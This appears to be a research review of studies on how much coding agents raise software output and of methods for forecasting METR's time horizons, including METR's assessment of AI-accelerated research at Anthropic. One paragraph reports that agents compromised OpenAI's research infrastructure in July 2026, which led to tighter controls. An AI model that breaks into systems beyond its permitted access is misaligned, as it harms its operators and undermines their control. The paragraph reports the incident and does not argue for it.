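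Epoch AI's study of Codex's public code comes somewhat closer to measuring the value of the work, because it covers only changes that the project accepted. Among 41 core contributors, the share of days with work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

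### Finding AI-written code

The best-known estimate of AI's share of code comes from a paper in *Science* by Simone Daniotti and colleagues. They analysed more than 30 million Python contributions by roughly 160,000 developers on GitHub, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. AI's share in the United States rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% in early 2025, while China's reached 12%, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. Less experienced programmers used AI more, but experienced ones got the productivity gains.

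The study's denominator is newly written functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program. The study leaves out other languages and private code, and it ended just as coding agents were arriving.

To find the AI-written functions, the researchers trained a classifier. An earlier preprint, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), describes training it partly on artificially generated examples. Any such classifier misses some AI-written code and flags some human code by mistake, so

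measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Classifier errors make growth hard to estimate when early figures are low. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a classifier detects 80% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 4% of human-written ones. If it flags 5% of all functions, the true AI-written share is only about 1.3%. If it later flags 29%, the true share is about 33%. The true share would have grown 25-fold, while the measured share rose less than sixfold.

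Labels avoid false alarms but miss much more AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI, such as labels, in public projects at 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests had such traces. That is a minimum, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace. The company that He and colleagues studied has a policy of labelling AI-written changes, and about 90% of its changes carried the label by April 2026. Part of the difference is due to greater AI use, because the company was pushing its staff to use AI, and part is due to labelling.

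### The firm that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He et al. obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company achieved the doubling in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Developers who were active in both periods increased their output 2.15-fold, so staff turnover doesn't explain the rise.

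To estimate how much of this doubling came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, then kept growing with use. At April's level of use, AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at the same time, in early 2026. Some of it may also have come from AI, through better models or automated reviewers, so the researchers put AI's total effect at between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. Two stricter statistical methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

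People seem to have done little to game the target, for instance by splitting one change into two, though making a target public encourages this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Nor did the extra changes break things in an obvious way. The share that developers reverted fell slightly, and developers opened bug fixes no more often after merging AI-written changes than they opened new features. But a revert requires someone to notice a problem, and people were looking less closely:

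| Measure of review | Before | April 2026 or latest |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. These figures imply that roughly nine times as many changes went without human review. The share of changes that were reverted stayed flat, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but much weaker evidence about security flaws or code that will be hard to change in two years.

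He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it put no limits on spending and had many new projects. Their measure also stops at the merged change, so it can't show whether customers got more or better software.

### From commits to downloads

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses public GitHub activity and Microsoft's internal records for more than 100,000 developers. It distinguishes three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code; and agents that work on a task remotely, such as Codex.

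The researchers matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing people in the same year would have been risky, because many supposed non-users may use AI privately. But anything else that changed between the two years can look like an effect of AI. As a check, they applied the method to two non-AI coding tools and found very small effects.

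Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when developers added the second kind of tool, and by 180% with all three. Other measures rose by very different amounts. Dividing the growth in releases by the growth in each kind of activity gives the number of releases per unit of activity, compared with before:

| Measure | Level with all three kinds of tool | Releases per unit, compared with before |
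|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 8% |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 33% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 46% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 52% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 87% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | – |

For every 100 commits before AI, there were 280 afterwards, but releases rose by only 30%, so releases per commit fell by about 54%. The additional commits look even less productive on their own, since each led to about a sixth as many releases as an earlier commit.

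These ratios are rough because the release figure comes from a much smaller group. The researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for people who had released something in the weeks before adopting the tool, and only 7,335 of the about 57,000 people who adopted GitHub's remote agent had done so. AI raised commits less for developers who were already active, and people who publish releases may well be more active than average. If their commits only doubled, releases per commit fell by 35% instead of 54%. The ratios are also rough because a release can contain more than it used to.

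The researchers tracked new apps on four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had increased since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Their total use in the first three months after release, measured by downloads or ratings, hadn't risen on any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach a modest audience. MIT Sloan's summary also reports no matching increase in downloads or reviews.

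The study covers people who adopted the tools by December 2025, so it leaves out nearly all the stronger models of 2026. It also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, where agents may help most.

The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. Demirer and colleagues found that agents such as Claude Code raised pull requests by 65%, which is within the range that He and colleagues reported for a company where Claude Code was the main tool.

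### Why more code can mean little more software

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. The key number in their model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human work at the next stage. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In a one-stage version of such a model, if AI makes code free and people do no more of the other work than before, output can grow at most by a factor of

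(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

where *s* is coding's share of the cost and *σ* is the elasticity. Suppose that coding is half the cost. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could at most double. With 0.25, it could rise by only 26%, and an eightfold increase in code would already deliver nearly all of that.

However, a bottleneck may mean either that people haven't got round to using agents' good work, or that they are holding the work back because it isn't good enough.

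At He and colleagues' company, slow review seems mostly to leave AI capability unused. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. But they needed no more rounds of revision, so they seem to have spent the extra time waiting for a busy reviewer. Some of the delay elsewhere is justified, since maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half the code that passed automatic tests.

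Code can also go unreviewed. In *Comprehension Audits*, people who ran whole fleets of agents had the smallest share of their changes reviewed, below 30%, compared with about 50% for the same group in early 2024. For other AI-assisted work, the gap in review disappeared after the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor produced.

Further checks can expose faults that the original tests missed. Malo and colleagues describe a scientific program in which an agent's code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist in charge noticed that one calculation was physically invalid. An automatic scorer would have counted the code as a success, so measured capability is too high in such cases.

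Security rules can quickly reduce the use of a model even when its capabilities haven't changed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning with those models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, and the total hardly changed. These figures cover experiments on the models, not coding with them. Rules can also respond to a real weakness. In July, OpenAI had tightened controls after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and an agent that nobody can trust with access to a system is less useful than you would expect from its test scores.

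Cost wasn't much of an obstacle at He and colleagues' company. Its spending on Claude Code grew from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At 44 pull requests per developer per month, the April figure comes to about $19 per pull request, far less than the cost of an engineer's time. But that was roughly twelve times the figure nine months earlier, and a company with a fixed budget might have stopped increasing its spending well before then.

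Gains seem to depend heavily on users' habits. The top quarter of users produced about three times as many pull requests as before, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing, although all had the same tools and no spending limit. This suggests that much of the tools' capability goes unused, unless the heavy users had more suitable work or were already becoming more productive. The agents themselves also seem to be limited, because AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

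New apps may have so few users because demand is weak, because the apps are poor, or because people haven't found them yet. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. App store data may also miss some demand. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked. Purchased software's share of US investment has also continued to grow.

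Different observations would separate the two explanations in each case:

| Cause of the gap | Evidence that capability is going unused | Evidence that capability was overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Review | More reviewers clear the queue and accept the same share of changes | With more reviewers, the share accepted falls |
| Testing | Stricter tests find no more faults in agents' code than in people's | Stricter tests find many more |
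| Security rules | Use recovers when the rules are lifted, without new incidents | Incidents follow, or agents fail at tasks in the restricted systems |
| Cost | Accepted work rises when an employer pays for unlimited use | Spending rises but accepted work doesn't |
| Habit | Light users chosen at random for training catch up with heavy users | Trained users still gain nothing on similar work |
| Weak demand | People who try the new apps keep using them, but few try them | Many people try them and soon stop |

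Most of these would be easy experiments for a large employer. For now, the evidence supports a mixture of both explanations.

### Why use and capability move separately

If models stopped improving tomorrow, their use could keep growing for years. Suppose that 30% of programmers regularly hand work to agents, and that every month 10% of the others start. After a year, 80% would be doing so:

1 − 0.7 × 0.9¹² ≈ 0.80

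Each developer could also hand over more work as they learned what the agents could do. At the company in He and colleagues' study, output grew as developers gained experience with AI, and AI users didn't gain measurably more than non-users after any of three major model releases. That comparison is weak, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. Still, developers clearly took months to get the full benefit of a model.

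The reverse can happen too. Once 98% of a company's staff use a tool, the number of users can't show whether next year's model is ten times better. User counts saturate just as benchmarks do, and measures such as spending or running time then continue to rise for their own reasons. Recent growth rates show how little the different series have in common:

| Series | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
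|---|---|---|---|
| Median agent spending per researcher at OpenAI | April to late August 2026 | 12 times | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Claude Code spending per developer at He and colleagues' company | July 2025 to April 2026 | 20 times | 2 months |
| Active Codex users, from Johnston and colleagues | First half of 2026 | Over 5 times | Under 2.6 months |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Estimate of November 2026 | – | 3.6 months |
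| Pull requests per developer at He and colleagues' company | Early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.1 times | About 13 months |

Agents would appear to be improving about three times as fast as METR estimates if capability were measured by OpenAI's spending, but less than a third as fast if it were measured by pull requests.

New models do affect use. Daniotti and colleagues saw AI-written code increase soon after major releases, and Demirer and colleagues found that the productivity effects of coding tools tracked model launches. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, the number of new Claude Code users also rose sharply around the release of Opus 4 in May 2025. But the jump in new Codex users came in early June 2025, when OpenAI gave the agent internet access. Weekly new users then stayed roughly level through the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

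## Making a forecast and scoring it

A simple forecast needs only a starting level and a growth rate. The best public model in Kinniment and colleagues' update had a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. Twelve months later, the horizon would be about 270 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, or about 89 hours if it doubled every seven months. A useful forecast also needs an interval around its central figure and terms precise enough for someone else to check it later.

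### Writing a question that somebody can settle

Two people could disagree about the answer to "How good will coding agents be in a year?" even after the year is over. A better question is "What is the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have published by 30 November 2027 for a publicly available model, on the task suite from its November 2026 update?"

The wording names the suite because the same model can have quite different horizons on two METR suites. It gives the success rate because an 80% horizon can be a tenth as long as a 50% one. It refers to public models because companies have stronger unreleased ones. It sets a deadline for publication because METR's results often appear weeks after a model does.

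The question also needs a rule, set in advance, for missing or incomplete answers. In May 2026, METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours. If it publishes only "at least 100 hours" next year, the forecaster could score only the probability given to horizons of 100 hours or more. If METR retires the suite, the forecaster could void the question or use a conversion described beforehand.

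### A worked projection

The forecaster next decides how uncertain the starting level and the growth rate are. It is easiest to express both in doublings:

log₂ *h* = log₂ 27 + *e* + *r* × *t*

Here *h* is the published horizon after *t* years, *r* is the number of doublings per year, and *e* is the measurement error in both the 27-hour estimate and the later one that settles the question. Suppose that *e* and *r* have bell-shaped distributions. The standard deviation of *e* is 0.7 doublings, while *r* has an average of 3.33 (one doubling every 3.6 months) and a standard deviation of 1. The doubling time then has an 80% chance of being between 2.6 and 5.9 months, and about a 5% chance of being seven months or longer. The standard deviations are a judgement based on how much METR's estimates have varied between suites and periods.

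To simulate the forecast, a computer draws a random *e* and a random *r*, calculates *h*, and repeats this 10,000 times. With the results in order, the 5,000th is the median, and the 1,000th and 9,000th are the ends of an 80% interval:

| Months ahead | Median | 80% interval | Share of the variance due to the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 40 to 184 hours | 34% |
| 12 | 272 hours | 92 to 805 hours | 67% |
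| 24 | 2,743 hours | 418 to 18,000 hours | 89% |

The error in the starting level is the same size however far ahead the forecast looks, while the error in the growth rate accumulates. This is easier to see in dates. The time until the horizon reaches *H* hours is

months = *d* × log₂(*H* / *h*₀)

where *d* is the doubling time in months and *h*₀ is the starting level. If the true starting level were 54 hours instead of 27, every date would come one doubling time earlier, whether the target was a week of work or a year. An error in *d* matters more for distant targets:

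| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months | 21 months |

Malo and colleagues made a similar projection from Time Horizon 1.1, using a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. Their central date for the working month was September 2027, with an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. The slower trend since 2019 gave a central date of November 2028, nine months after that interval ends. They produced the interval by resampling the models, so it doesn't account for the choice of start year or tasks. At 80% success, their two trends put the working month between September 2028 and August 2030.

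Finally, the forecaster should write down in advance what would change the forecast, which makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result. In the example, a best published horizon below 40 hours in May 2027 would fall outside the 80% interval. Doubling every seven months would give 49 hours by then, and doubling every 3.6 months would give 86. With a measurement error of 0.7 doublings, a result of 40 hours would be about three times as likely under the slower trend as under the faster one. Someone who had considered the faster trend three times as likely should then consider the two about equally likely.

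### Three shapes for the curve

The projection assumes that the doubling time stays constant. The table compares it with two other curves that also start at 27 hours. In the faster-than-exponential one, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The levelling-off curve is S-shaped, with a ceiling of 500 hours:

| Months ahead | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Levelling off |
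|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 90 hours | 77 hours |
| 12 | 272 hours | 389 hours | 183 hours |
| 24 | 2,743 hours | about 37,000 hours | 427 hours |
| 36 | about 28,000 hours | No limit | 492 hours |

After six months, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by only 17%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. After two years, they differ by a factor of 87. Past data can't show whether growth is exponential or S-shaped either, because an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it nears its ceiling. By the time it is half the exponential's value, it has already reached about half its ceiling.

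*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. It says that the gains from larger models and more data had already levelled off, and that rapid improvements in reasoning kept the horizon growing for a while. Its S-shaped curve is roughly straight from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, to the time of writing in early 2026.

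The general point is sound, but that particular curve has not held up well. An S-shaped curve is straightest at its midpoint, which is half its ceiling. The longest horizon METR had measured by the end of 2025 was about five hours, so a midpoint in that period implies a ceiling of at most about ten hours. METR has since measured a horizon of 27 hours on harder tasks. The fit also minimised squared errors in hours, so a 10% miss on a model with a five-hour horizon counted for far more than a complete miss on GPT-2. Fitting the logarithms of the horizons, as METR does, gives the same percentage error the same weight for every model.

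The case for faster-than-exponential growth rests partly on how people organise long projects. Cotra observed in March that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a team can split a month-long project into parts. If year-long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size. Their horizon would then rise sharply without much gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

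Forecasters who agree on the data can still disagree widely about dates. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Their medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, and the dates by which they were 90% confident it would happen ranged from April 2030 to October 2070. They named two weaknesses of forecasting this from time horizons: nobody knows what time horizon the milestone requires, and people disagree strongly about whether time horizons are growing faster than exponentially.

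They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If the current speed-up is *u*, the milestone needs a speed-up of *U*, and the gain above 1 doubles every *d* months, then

months = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. These estimates put the milestone 21 months away, in May 2028. The method has a clearer end point, but it depends on estimates of present speed-up, which METR found hard to measure in its trials.

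### What could bend the trend

Slower growth in computing power is one possible cause of a slowdown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time, which has been 131 days since 2023, would lengthen to about 285 days. The paper's range for the algorithmic share is 31% to 71%, which gives a doubling time of 185 to 423 days.

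Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders who overestimate the compute will attribute gains to it that came from better algorithms.

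A shortage of chips could still slow progress, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If computing power stopped growing, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, so the calculation above is too optimistic for that case.

Training methods could speed up the trend or slow it down. Reinforcement learning produced rapid gains while it used a small share of companies' computing power. Once it uses a large share, companies can't keep giving it ten times more computing power without buying far more chips.

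Progress in pretraining, the earlier stage of training, seems to have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity, the measure of error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. With so few models, both the date of the change and the new rate are uncertain.

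Better text prediction doesn't translate directly into longer horizons. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models that predicted text equally well, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as among the best open models (interval 35% to 75%). So about half of the progress came from something other than better text prediction, such as later training. Ivanov is far from certain that the same is true of the leading companies' private models.

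The third possible cause is AI speeding up AI research. Better agents would help build their successors sooner, which could shorten the doubling time. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct outside evidence on whether this has begun.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

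The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors.

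METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

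Outsiders can't check the most important steps in this argument. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR couldn't describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

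The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. The index scores alone support the claim that Anthropic's progress has sped up, though estimates of the size of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. The 80% attributed to AI depends much more on METR's judgement. All of this concerns well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

A company's published summary can also differ from its internal view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of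 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explained why doubling the overall pace would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Capability grows through both better algorithms and more computing power. If algorithms normally supply a share *s* of the growth and computing power doesn't speed up, algorithmic progress has to multiply by

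(1 + *s*) / *s*

to double the total. That is 3 if *s* is a half and 2.5 if it is two thirds. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, multiplying it by 3 takes nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the overall speed-up, Cotra's range was four to nine times. She then raised her estimate to about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster.

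Anthropic's employees informally estimated a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is consistent with the calculation, but METR's trial with developers showed how unreliable such impressions can be. Anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up of researchers unbelievable would have to dispute that AI caused most of the acceleration, or that labour and experiments matter equally.

METR's assessment is a reason to give faster-than-exponential growth more weight in a forecast of time horizons, but not to multiply the current growth rate by 1.9. The doubling time of 3.6 months comes partly from models that companies built during the speed-up, so multiplying the rate would count some of the acceleration twice.

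### How earlier forecasts did

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated a trend in which the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. They predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The deadline is in 2030, but progress is well ahead of the trend. Starting from about an hour in March 2025, the trend would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. METR measured 27 hours, nearly four times as long, on harder tasks.

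Malo and colleagues tested the older trend more systematically. They fitted it only to leading models released before February 2025, then compared its predictions with the eight later models METR had measured. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, by a median factor of 3.6.

If each model had an independent 50% chance of beating the trend, the chance of all eight beating it would be 1 in 256. But the eight were tested on the same task suite and share many training methods, so one change in the pace of progress could have put them all above the trend. The test is strong evidence that the old trend was too slow for 2025 and early 2026, but it provides little evidence about whether the newer trend will be too slow for 2027.

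An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would start to slow that year and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. The author expected reinforcement learning to take up a large part of companies' computing power, which would end the easy gains. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown, but it covers growth over a period, so it might not yet show a change in the last few months. The prediction for 2027 is still open, and the essay also allowed that growth could instead speed up if AI accelerates research inside the companies.

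Cotra's January forecast is the easiest to score because it had a median and an interval. Her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because growth might have sped up.

In March, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. A bell curve fitted to the logarithms of her January figures puts the probability of horizons that long at only about 1%. So far, the January forecast looks better. At the current pace, 27 hours in November would become about 33 by the end of December. Cotra may have given too much weight to a single, very uncertain estimate, although her March guess was for METR's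 old task suite, and the new tasks are harder.

The AI Futures Project has revised its view of growth several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. METR's November figure was shorter still, at 3.6 months.

In August, the project judged that the world was moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. The two results are compatible because the August figure covers all progress and the November figure only the part due to AI.

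In even the most aggressive of the project's August forecasts, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November was under 4%. The forecasters treated the result as a sign that their model was wrong, although an event that unlikely can occur even when a model is good. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The median is February 2027 in the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 speed-up.

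Other forecasters had also expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If the redacted evidence is weaker than METR believes, the earlier forecasts may look more accurate again. Naam would lower all such forecasts, because agents do much worse on delegated work than in tests.

Most of these forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, though Cotra's March guess and, overall, *AI 2027* probably overestimated it. A forecaster who adjusts only for the most recent surprise is likely to overcorrect.

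### Scoring a forecast after the suite has changed

A forecast that gives an interval can get a numerical score. One standard rule adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing it:

score = width + (2 / *α*) × distance by which the result misses

Lower scores are better. *α* is the probability the forecaster gave to results outside the interval. For time horizons, it makes sense to measure both width and distance in doublings. Each doubling by which the result falls outside the interval then adds 10 points to the score for an 80% interval and 5 points for a 60% one.

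The worked projection's 80% interval for November 2027 runs from 92 to 805 hours, which is 3.1 doublings wide. If METR reports 300 hours, this forecast scores 3.1, while a narrower forecast of 200 to 400 hours scores 1. If METR reports 50 hours, the wide forecast scores about 12 and the narrow one scores 21. Narrowing an interval therefore improves (lowers) a forecaster's average score only if results still fall inside it often enough.

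In January, Cotra gave a 60% chance that the horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours, an interval 1.4 doublings wide. METR's result of 27 hours is inside it, so the provisional score is the width, 1.4. But Cotra made the forecast when METR was using easier tasks. If the same model would have had a 100-hour horizon on those tasks, the result would be 1.3 doublings above the interval and the score would be 8.

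The best solution is to test some models on both suites and convert the new result:

equivalent on the old suite = new result × (linking model's old horizon / linking model's new horizon)

Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours on the old suite but 6 on the new one. METR's 27 hours would be equivalent to 54 on the old suite, and Cotra's January score would be 3.6. The equivalent would reach the 100 hours she guessed in March only if horizons on the old suite were 3.7 times as long as on the new one.

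The choice of linking model can change the converted result considerably. When METR changed suites in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% but Opus 4.5's rose by only 11%. A 10-hour result on the newer suite therefore converts to about 6.5 hours on the older one if GPT-5 is the linking model, and to 9 hours if Opus 4.5 is. It is best to use several linking models with horizons close to the forecast and report the range. This kind of conversion becomes impossible once the best models pass nearly everything on the old suite.

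A forecaster can also predict the growth rate alongside the level. Anyone can then check it by calculating the growth on any suite that includes models from both the start and the end of the period. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times barely change when human times are wrong, which makes them a fairer test than levels. They can still change when the tasks do. January's revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, so a forecast of 150 days would have been too fast on the old suite and too slow on the new one.

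If no conversion is possible, the forecast should count as unresolved, because choosing a suite after seeing the results would let almost any forecaster claim success. Forecasters can prepare for an unresolved forecast by also publishing the probability that the question can't be settled. That probability shouldn't be small for a 12-month forecast about a test that METR has already revised twice in 2026.
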